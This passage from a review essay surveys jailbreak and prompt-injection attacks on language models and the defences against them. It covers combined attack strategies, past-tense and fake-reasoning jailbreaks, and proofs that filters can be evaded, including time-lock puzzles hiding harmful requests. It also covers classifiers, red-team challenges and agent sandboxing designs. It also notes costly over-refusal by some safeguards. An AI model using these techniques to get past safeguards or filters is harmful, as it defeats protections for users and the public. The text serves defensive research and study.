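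Even then, the developer could train on the combinations. Ten examples of each combination would be 13,500 attacks, less than twice the number of successful injections that PISmith collected against one small model. The number of combinations grows quickly as techniques are added (the 34 in Damianakis and Psounis's catalogue give 6,579 combinations of up to three), but an attacker model can write thousands of attacks, so a large developer can manage combinations of known strategies.

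An unknown strategy is harder to defend against. A twenty-first strategy adds 211 attacks that the developer hasn't trained on: the strategy by itself, 20 pairs and 190 triples. A model that refuses whenever it detects a known strategy might stop the 210 pairs and triples, but the attacker can use the new strategy alone. Such a model will also refuse harmless requests, as Claude v1.3 did with role play.

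Some evidence suggests that truly new attack strategies are rare. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports breaking twelve defences without noticing any completely new strategy. PIPETTE also assumes that a dictionary of earlier strategies can explain part of a later attack. There is weaker evidence that a model that learns to resist individual strategies will also resist combinations of them. Wei and colleagues tested three simple attacks separately and then together on the same 32 requests.

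| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| All three together | 56% | 66% |

Claude complied with 21 requests when the attacks were combined. Used separately, one attack succeeded five times, another succeeded twelve times, and the enthusiastic opening never worked. Even if those successes were all on different requests, the separate attacks broke at most 17, so at least four requests succeeded only with the combination. The GPT-4 figures don't show whether the same was true there, because the separate attacks could have broken up to 81% of the requests between them.

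*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis, that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined because the combination goes beyond what safety training covered. It reports results from compound attacks that support the hypothesis.

Neither study refutes the reply, because neither trained a model thoroughly on every part before testing the combinations. A fair test would train a model on the strategies known at a certain date and their combinations, then measure how often people succeed in attacking it with whatever they discover later. Classifying the later attacks as new or recombined would not be enough, because any attack can count as a recombination if the categories are broad enough. For example, a fake chain of thought could count as impersonation, which is a very old strategy, yet it still worked on GPT-5.1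 almost every time.

### Reasoning from written rules

Ordinary refusal training shows a model many requests that it should refuse and leaves it to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules themselves. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives a model requests along with the relevant parts of the company's written policies, and records its reasoning and answers. A judge model that can see the policies filters these examples, and OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples teaches the model to recall the policies and reason about them without being shown them. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, and the judge that sets the reward can also see the policies.

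A model trained this way should be harder to fool with a disguised request, because it interprets the request before determining whether to help. In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in ROT13 for a payment method that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses. Wei and colleagues had expected ROT13 to become a weakness once models could read it, but in this example decoding it helps the model refuse. The reasoning serves much the same purpose as Broomfield and colleagues' rewriting step, but it happens inside the model.

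OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. It also claims "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but in the announcement it gives no figures for this and doesn't explain how far those scenarios differed from the training data. The jailbreak results come from StrongREJECT, a fixed benchmark, so they don't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapts.

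Past-tense questions still worked on early versions of these models. Within twenty tries per request, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got harmful answers from o1-mini on 84% of requests and from o1-preview on 78%, although their stricter judge put both figures at 50% and the answers were often less specific than those of other models. Input filters around the models were also weaker against past-tense requests, blocking only 27% of them compared with 78% of direct requests.

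In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning typically included a recognition that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. It understood the request but misjudged whether to answer. Reasoning can help a model decode a request written in cipher, but a past-tense question is already readable, and the model has to decide whether an account of how people did something also works as instructions. Whether it decides correctly depends on how well the rules cover the case and how well the model applies them. Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate, as the fake chain-of-thought attacks showed.

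Other developers have copied the method by training small models on the written reasoning of larger ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied six of these small models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. The models learned to write out reasoning about safety but still sometimes gave harmful answers. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time.

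To find out where the harmful replies came from, they compared each student with the same model before training. Both models read the request and the reply, and the program measured the similarity of their internal states at the last token:

s = (h₁ · h₀) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₀‖)

where h₁ is the trained student's state, h₀ is the original model's, and s is 1 when they point in the same direction. Harmful replies tended to have a higher s, so the student was processing them much as it had before the safety training. Choosing the reply with the lowest s out of eight cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three collections of harmful requests, although scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8% and 11%. The safety training had apparently left some of the old behaviour in place beneath the new reasoning. These students were far smaller than o1 and learned from another model's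 reasoning, so they are a poor guide to how well the method works at OpenAI.

### Training on plain harmful requests alone

The most direct challenge to the argument comes from an experiment with no jailbreaks in the training data. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave a model's weights unchanged and add a small controller to some of its attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. While the model reads the prompt, the controller multiplies the output of each selected head by

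α = exp[ λ tanh( q·w / √d + b ) ]

where q is a list of d numbers representing what the head is looking for at that point in the text, and w and b are what the controller learns. With λ set to log 5, the factor α always lies between one-fifth and five. The controller can therefore turn a head down or up, depending on the prompt, but can't change what kind of information it passes on. Training also chooses which heads to adjust, up to a fifth of them.

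In the most relevant experiment, the researchers trained the controller on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. They then tested it on five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion weights, using 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types. The models rejected 96.4% of the prompts on average, compared with 71.2% without the controller. Excluding plain harmful requests, which were one of the nine types, lowers the average only to 96.1%. Over-refusal rose from 8.6% to 10.3%. Results were similar when the controller was trained instead on human-written jailbreaks (98.3% rejected) or GCG strings (97.2%).

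In this case, refusal clearly extended beyond the training data, probably because the models could already refuse harmful requests. Fifteen requests are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, and Obidov and colleagues took the refusals in their training data from each model's existing behaviour. The controller seems to make that behaviour easier to trigger. It is less clear that the attacks were new to the models, because most of them had already had some safety training from their developers. The nine attack types are also less varied than they sound, because six are strings of tokens found by gradient search. The other three are plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR.

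With AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests, the five models gave helpful answers to 98.5% of harmless requests, so they hadn't simply started refusing everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples led the same models to reject 96.1% of attacks, but they then gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of harmless requests.

The researchers also let the attackers adapt by running GCG and PAIR directly against the models with the controller in place, again after training on plain requests alone. The average rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for undefended models facing the same two attacks. The effect of adapting is clearest with PAIR, and the table gives its success rate against each model.

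| Model | No defence | AttentionSwitch, static PAIR prompts | AttentionSwitch, PAIR revised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 62.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 69.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 52.8% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 2.6% | 10.6% |

On Llama, an attacker who could see the defended model's replies regained most of the success that the defence had removed, even though the static test made the problem look almost solved. On the other four models, more than half of the protection remained. PAIR is also an old and fairly weak attack, and nobody has yet reported testing AttentionSwitch against a search as strong as the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

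## What mathematical results say about complete protection

A test can't establish that no successful attack exists, however many attacks a model resists. Researchers have tried to settle that question by proof, both for trained models and for the filters and rewriting steps that developers put around them. The proofs' implications for real systems depend mostly on their assumptions.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

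Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can bring it back. They treat the trained model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is the bad source's share before anyone types a prompt. A prompt changes the shares because it is evidence about which source is writing. After a prompt s, the bad source's share is

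w(s) = α P₋(s) / [ α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s) ]

Suppose α is one in a thousand, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one.

| Sentences in the prompt | Share of the bad source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% |

If more training cut α to one in a million, the attacker would need only three more sentences to get the same result.

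The theorem gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). It assumes that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt, and that the two sources stay distinguishable. The measure of this is β, a lower limit on the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per sentence (about 2.3 in the example, the logarithm of ten). Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

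(1/β) × [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The proof takes the prompt from the bad source itself, so each new sentence tends to shift the odds further towards that source. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer adds little to the length.

Other safeguards also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but they do not make the attack impossible. The attacker has to outweigh the evidence for the good source that comes from standing instructions to behave well and from the model's own polite replies earlier in a conversation. If the developer generates n replies and shows only the best behaved, the prompt needs another (log n)/β sentences. In the example, choosing from a thousand replies would add three sentences.

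Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, with disagreeableness as the bad behaviour. They couldn't extract a bad source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated, and a standing instruction delayed this by about one sentence. Using the same method, they estimated that β, which measures how easily a prompt can single out the bad behaviour, was about five times smaller in the untuned Llama 2. They therefore conjecture that refusal training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

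Disagreeableness is easy to elicit because the model only has to adopt an attitude. Someone who wants a recipe for a toxic gas needs the model to give accurate information as well as comply. The theorem's score also covers only the next sentence.

The theorem also assumes more about the bad source than it seems to. The source must keep behaving badly and hold a fixed share α over texts of any length. A model that slips in 1% of its sentences, at random and whatever came before, doesn't meet this condition, because the probability of n slips in a row is 0.01ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed α. Such a model behaves badly with nonzero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely to do so. The theorem covers something more like a hidden persona, which a prompt can bring out and which then persists. Only experiments can show whether refusal training leaves one behind. Pathmanathan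 and Huang's small models processed their harmful replies much as they had before safety training, which suggests that it sometimes does.

### Defences that rewrite inputs

Some defences leave the model alone and rewrite the prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that such a defence cannot have all of the following properties:

- Continuity: it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
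- Utility preservation: it leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The function f(x) measures how far the model's response to prompt x departs from safe behaviour, and x is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. Assume that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece. If the defence D, which rewrites prompts, is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, then there is a prompt z with f(z) = τ and D(z) = z. The defence therefore leaves z unchanged even though z is not safe, since f(z) is not below τ.

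The proof is easiest to follow when prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ is 0.5. The defence must leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged because they are all safe. A continuous defence therefore cannot move 0.5 either, since that would mean treating almost identical prompts very differently.

A prompt exactly at the threshold may do no harm, if the developer has set the threshold low enough. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a second result about prompts above it. Let K be the largest factor by which the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ the most it can lower f per unit of distance it moves a prompt. The defence can move a prompt at distance t from z by at most (K + 1)t, so it can lower f by at most ℓ(K + 1)t. If f rises from z at a rate G greater than ℓ(K + 1), the defence can't offset the rise, and a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. When the defence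 moves prompts in the direction in which f falls fastest, this condition fails and the second result doesn't apply.

The program Lean has checked the proofs, so any doubt is about how well their assumptions fit real defences. The least realistic assumption is that the defence is continuous. A defence that replaces every suspicious prompt with a fixed harmless one treats nearly identical prompts on either side of its cut-off very differently, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it gives complete protection. The researchers' own experiment illustrates this. They placed prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid according to how indirect the prompts were and how much authority they claimed, and 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe. A discontinuous defence left 55 unsafe when it could move a prompt by one cell, 3 when it could move it by five, and none when it could move it by eight. The experiment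 didn't test whether the moved prompts still asked for what the user wanted.

Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between one string and the next, so they don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues prove separately that, for finite sets of prompts, a complete defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is a minor limitation, since any defence that replaces attacks with a standard harmless prompt does this on purpose. However, a developer who wants a record of attacks has to make it before the defence rewrites them.

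The theorems don't cover training, output filters or systems that can reject a prompt, so they are no evidence against refusal training. They also don't cover Broomfield and colleagues' rewriting step, because it could end in a refusal.

### Messages that a filter has no time to read

A filter reads the prompt or the reply and decides whether to block it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones for some models. By their main theorem, for any program G that writes a wide variety of innocent prompts, there is a model M′ and an attacker G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts make M′ produce harmful output. Under that assumption, no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish these prompts from G's.

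A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. The one in the proof asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n has to square r and take the remainder t times in succession, and extra computers don't help. Someone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p is 7, q is 11 and t is 10, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, because 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. With r = 2 the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use far larger primes and a t large enough that the filter runs out of time.

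The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker has G write an ordinary prompt using these bits instead. M′ recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from any other prompt from G.

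Ball and colleagues extend the result to other filters, with different assumptions.

| Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | input filters much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles |
| Attacker and model share a secret key | all efficient input filters | one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| Model has a public key | all efficient input filters | public-key encryption |
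| Harm hidden in the reply | efficient output filters, even slower than the model | time-lock puzzles |
| Filter may edit the prompt | efficient filters limited to certain edits | a watermark that survives those edits |

The attacks here need few resources, but the model is very unusual. M′ searches its prompts for hidden puzzles because the researchers designed it to. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but point out that artificial-looking flaws have led to real losses before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. This is a reason not to rely on a filter as the only safeguard around a model that might have hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show that filters fail around the models companies sell today.

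For output filters, the proof also relies on a definition of harm chosen to make it work, in which a reply counts as harmful if it contains a puzzle whose solution is harmful. A reader who didn't solve the puzzle would see nothing harmful in the reply.

The theorems apply to safeguards outside the model, so they do not rule out refusal by the model itself. M′ has to decrypt the request before it can obey, and a better-trained model could refuse at that point, as OpenAI's o1 did after decoding a request in ROT13. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model, which is a reason to train the model well.

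### Whether the cryptography still holds

The proof's example of a time-lock puzzle uses a number, n, of the same kind as RSA, a widely used encryption method. Anyone who can factor n into p and q can take the attacker's shortcut, so an attack on RSA could also work against the puzzle.

On 2 December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't name the affected systems, but it says they don't include the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Matthew Prince, head of the internet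 company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks with other reactions.

If Prince is right, the RSA-based puzzle may be weaker than Ball and colleagues assumed, but it could still work. A filter has to factor n within its short time limit, so a faster method defeats the puzzle only if it can meet that limit. The attacker can also choose larger primes. This version of the proof would fail only if a method could factor n quickly at every practical size.

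Ball and colleagues also mention recent puzzles based on learning with errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from equations that contain small random mistakes. This problem belongs to lattice cryptography. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the structured lattices behind two post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports a review panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel found no new attack using ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices.

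*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that on present evidence the mathematical foundations are not crumbling. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-wrote the filtering paper, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her conclusion seems right for these theorems, because they assume that some secure puzzle, one-way function or public-key system exists, and the published results leave candidates for each. The RSA-based example deserves less confidence than it did in 2025, at least until the companies say what they found.

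### What certified defences guarantee

Some defences are proven to work as long as the attacker makes only certain changes to a request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called erase-and-check, which protects against added strings of tokens like those GCG produces.

To guard against strings of up to d tokens at the end, the program deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If P is a harmful request and a is the added string, the guarantee is

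if the filter flags P and |a| ≤ d, then erase-and-check flags P + a

where |a| is the number of tokens in a. The proof is short: one of the shortened versions is P itself. The attacker may know everything about the defence and search for as long as they like, because no choice of a can prevent the program from checking P.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The approximate counts below are for a prompt of 100 tokens, including those the attacker adds.

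| Where the tokens may be | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 300 | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | 170,000 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check was guaranteed to detect 92% of a set of harmful requests, whatever string of up to 20 tokens an attacker added at the end. It passed 97% of safe prompts. With a small classifier trained for the task as the filter, it detected 100% of the harmful requests and passed 98% of the safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues got the figures for harmful requests by running the filter on the requests with no attack string added, so those figures don't depend on how good any attack is.

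More checks also make the filter more likely to block a safe prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 10% of safe prompts and 1,800 would block nearly all of them. To limit such errors, Kumar and colleagues trained their small classifier on shortened versions of safe prompts as well.

The guarantee applies only to harmful requests that the filter recognises in their plain form, so it doesn't cover the 8% that Llama 2 missed. It also doesn't cover rewording, because deleting tokens from a past-tense question or a translation won't generally restore the original request. As with limits on pixel changes, real attackers can make changes that the proof doesn't cover.

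Developers can give up the guarantee to save time. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG strings, but an attacker might find a string that this faster method misses.

### The cost of finding an attack

Cryptographers call a system with a 128-bit encryption key secure if nobody has a much better way to break it than guessing the key. Someone could guess correctly on the first try, but there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. By that standard, a language model could be secure even though some prompt would break it, as long as finding that prompt took enough work. None of these theorems sets a minimum amount of work for a real model.

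The number of successful attacks doesn't determine how much work it takes to find one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If one in a trillion worked, 10⁸² strings would succeed, but an attacker choosing at random would still need about a trillion tries to find one. GCG needs far fewer because it uses the model's gradient to guide its search.

Wolf and colleagues come closest to explaining how an attacker could find a prompt that works. They prove that, with a further assumption about how much the likelihood ratio varies, most long enough texts from the bad source will work. An attacker with a good imitation of the bad source can therefore use it to generate prompts instead of searching for a rare string. Such an imitation is easy to make for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune the model to misbehave. For a closed model, the attacker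 has to hope that an imitation built on another model is close enough. The developer can also limit the length of prompts or watch for long runs of bad text.

Only experiments can measure how much work it takes to break a real model. A proof that some attack exists would apply equally to Meta SecAlign and Claude Opus 4.5, but in experiments they took attackers very different amounts of work to break.

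## Defences added around the trained model

Developers can make a system harder to break without changing the model's weights. OpenAI supplements GPT-6 Astra's refusals with classifiers that flag harmful requests or replies, and with later checks for misuse. These layers are needed because Astra does not refuse every harmful request. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks that ask for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

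Some of these defences rely on known attacks, as retraining does. Others rely on a list of forbidden subjects or on rules about what an agent may do with the material it reads, so they have a better chance of stopping a new attack.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions on a subject, so an attacker can reuse it at every step of a long project such as making a chemical weapon. One classifier reads the prompt, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

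The classifiers' training data starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which subjects the model may discuss. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions about each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. A program then produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model given descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes additional attacks. The classifiers also train on harmless conversations from contractors to learn what not to flag.

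The constitution lists subjects, but the training data also contains known attacks. The reply classifier should depend less on these attacks, because a recipe for a toxic gas looks much the same however the attacker asked for it. To get past this classifier, the attacker also has to make the model disguise its answer.

The reply classifier also has to make its decision before the reply is finished. The main part of its training loss is

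L = −Σ [ y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ]

where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, that the complete reply will be harmful. This trains the classifier to recognise where a reply is heading. During training, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest estimate so far, because in actual use a single high score is enough to stop the reply.

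### What the red-teamers found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it and could earn up to $15,000 per report. They had to find one method that made the prototype answer ten questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports described a method that worked on all ten questions, although nine described one that worked on more than six.

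The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for a commercial product. The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to score points. One report's apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged its reply.

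A later version of the classifiers was much more practical. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase on chemistry questions, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On jailbreaks that used techniques left out of the training data, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. Some of these jailbreaks were entirely new, and some targeted classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers generalise beyond the attacks in their training data, but the test used a fixed set of jailbreaks.

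People could still find universal jailbreaks with enough work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question. Only four answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each.

### Cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in Anthropic's first classifier design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text to get it past the prompt classifier. They could also have the model answer in coded language that seemed harmless when a classifier checked only the reply. Both techniques made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one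 such attack and to 49% under another.

The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the original pair, so they added a less compute-intensive first stage to decide which exchanges the classifier needed to read. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state as it writes. The probe requires almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated that state.

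The probe's training avoids a flaw in the earlier loss, which penalised a classifier for seeing no harm in the harmless opening of a harmful reply. Each token now gets a weight of

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score for harm at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A low score early on therefore costs the probe very little, but a confident false alarm costs it a lot.

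The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. Their mistakes are less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the combination is stronger. Because the probe reads the model's internal state, it may also avoid some of the theoretical limits on outside filters.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

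| Version | Relative running cost | Red-team attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The drop in overhead is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first version's rate, testers would have found three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries are independent, testers would still find one or none by chance about one time in nine at that rate. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests.

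Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Automated attacks have since got past deployed classifiers, and outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe.

Prompt injections are harder to filter than dangerous information. Information on how to make a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it, but an instruction to forward an email may be legitimate if it comes from the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* broke several prompt injection filters.

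### Retraining a filter within hours

When attackers get past a classifier, the developer can retrain it much faster than the model it protects. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers prepare to block new jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to stop them all in advance. In their method, a language model uses one successful attack to generate up to a thousand similar ones with other harmful requests. The developer then trains a filter on these variants and ordinary prompts.

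The researchers tested this with six attack strategies and three language models, giving the filter one example of each strategy.

| Attacks used in the test | Fall in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The same strategies with new harmful requests | 99.6% |
| Unseen variants of those strategies | 93.6% |

The second figure doesn't measure protection against new strategies. For example, the researchers trained the filter on two ways of encoding a request and tested it on Morse code, which is another encoding. Rapid response depends entirely on known attacks, but new ones can be added to the list quickly. Writing the variants cut the average attack success rate across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%.

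Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, split by date. Training on variants of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic because people wrote the later attacks while trying to beat a real system, but both sets came from the same exercise. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but deploying it could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

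Peng and colleagues point out that a fast repair helps only if the developer notices the attack and the first few failures do little harm. If a single answer can cause a disaster, the repair comes too late.

### What developers do now

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and within days had to respond to a report that researchers at Amazon had got the model to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Access returned on 1 July.

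The danger of the bypass is disputed. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, while CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) records that the government took the report seriously because it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale to make such disagreements easier to settle. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic plans to use these ratings to decide how urgently to respond.

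Anthropic also gives its classifiers a "safety margin" by making them block many requests that are probably harmless. An attack that misleads the classifier only slightly will then usually yield nothing dangerous. This can help against unfamiliar attacks as well as known ones, but legitimate users have more of their requests blocked. In August, Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless requests.

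For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and did new automated red-teaming. Both companies also depend on outsiders to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

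The shop with the help-desk assistant can leave the PIN out of the assistant's instructions and have an ordinary program check what the customer types, which is simpler than using a classifier. No jailbreak can then extract the PIN from the model. An agent is harder to protect this way because it often needs private data and tools such as email to do its job.

Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL design (2025) divides an agent's work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes them as a planner that decides what to do without seeing what the tools return, and a quarantined model that reads their output but makes no decisions.

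Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to the client named in some meeting notes. The planner writes a short program that opens the notes, has the quarantined model extract the client's address, and sends the contract there. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to delete the user's files, the agent won't follow it, because the program has no step for deleting files and the planner never reads the instruction. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection or whether anyone has seen the strategy before.

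Planted text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. CaMeL's second safeguard is a layer of rules that checks each use of a tool, including where the data came from. A rule might stop the agent from sending a contract to an address it found in an untrusted document unless the user approves. Developers therefore don't need a list of attacks, as long as they have good rules about where data may go. Even then, a false statement in a document can end up in the agent's summary of it.

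*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of Python make it difficult to prove in advance where information will flow.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it makes agents less flexible. If a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in their inbox, the agent has to choose its actions after reading the emails, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The same problem arises in software repair when each step depends on the last error message. CaMeL also doesn't stop jailbreaks, because the planner has to read the user's request.

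### Making attacks expensive and short-lived

Several imperfect layers can stop more attacks than any one of them. If 10% of attacks get past the model's refusals and 5% get past a classifier, only 0.5% get past both, provided the failures are independent. They often aren't, because the same disguise can fool both. But an attacker who gets past the refusals still has to get past the classifier, as Anthropic told SecurityWeek in June 2026 when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5.

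Layered defences can also make a long project impractical. The best tester of Anthropic's prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of a fully detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use such a model only as an illustration, and a real attacker could retry the failed steps or look elsewhere.

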